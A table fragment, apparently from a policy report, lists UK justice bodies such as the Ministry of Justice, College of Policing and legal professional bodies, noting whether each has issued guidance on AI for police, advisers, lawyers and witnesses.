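| Ministry of Justice | Interview guidance, the Victims' Code and guidance on victims' advisers | Police, public services and advisers, and complainants through them | No specific guidance found. It made a general statement on technology in courts in November. |
| College of Policing | Authorised Professional Practice | Police officers and staff | No guidance found. It hosts PoliceAI. |
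| Bar and solicitors' bodies | Professional rules and guidance | Lawyers, and defence witnesses through them | General AI guidance exists. No criminal rule on warning witnesses found. |
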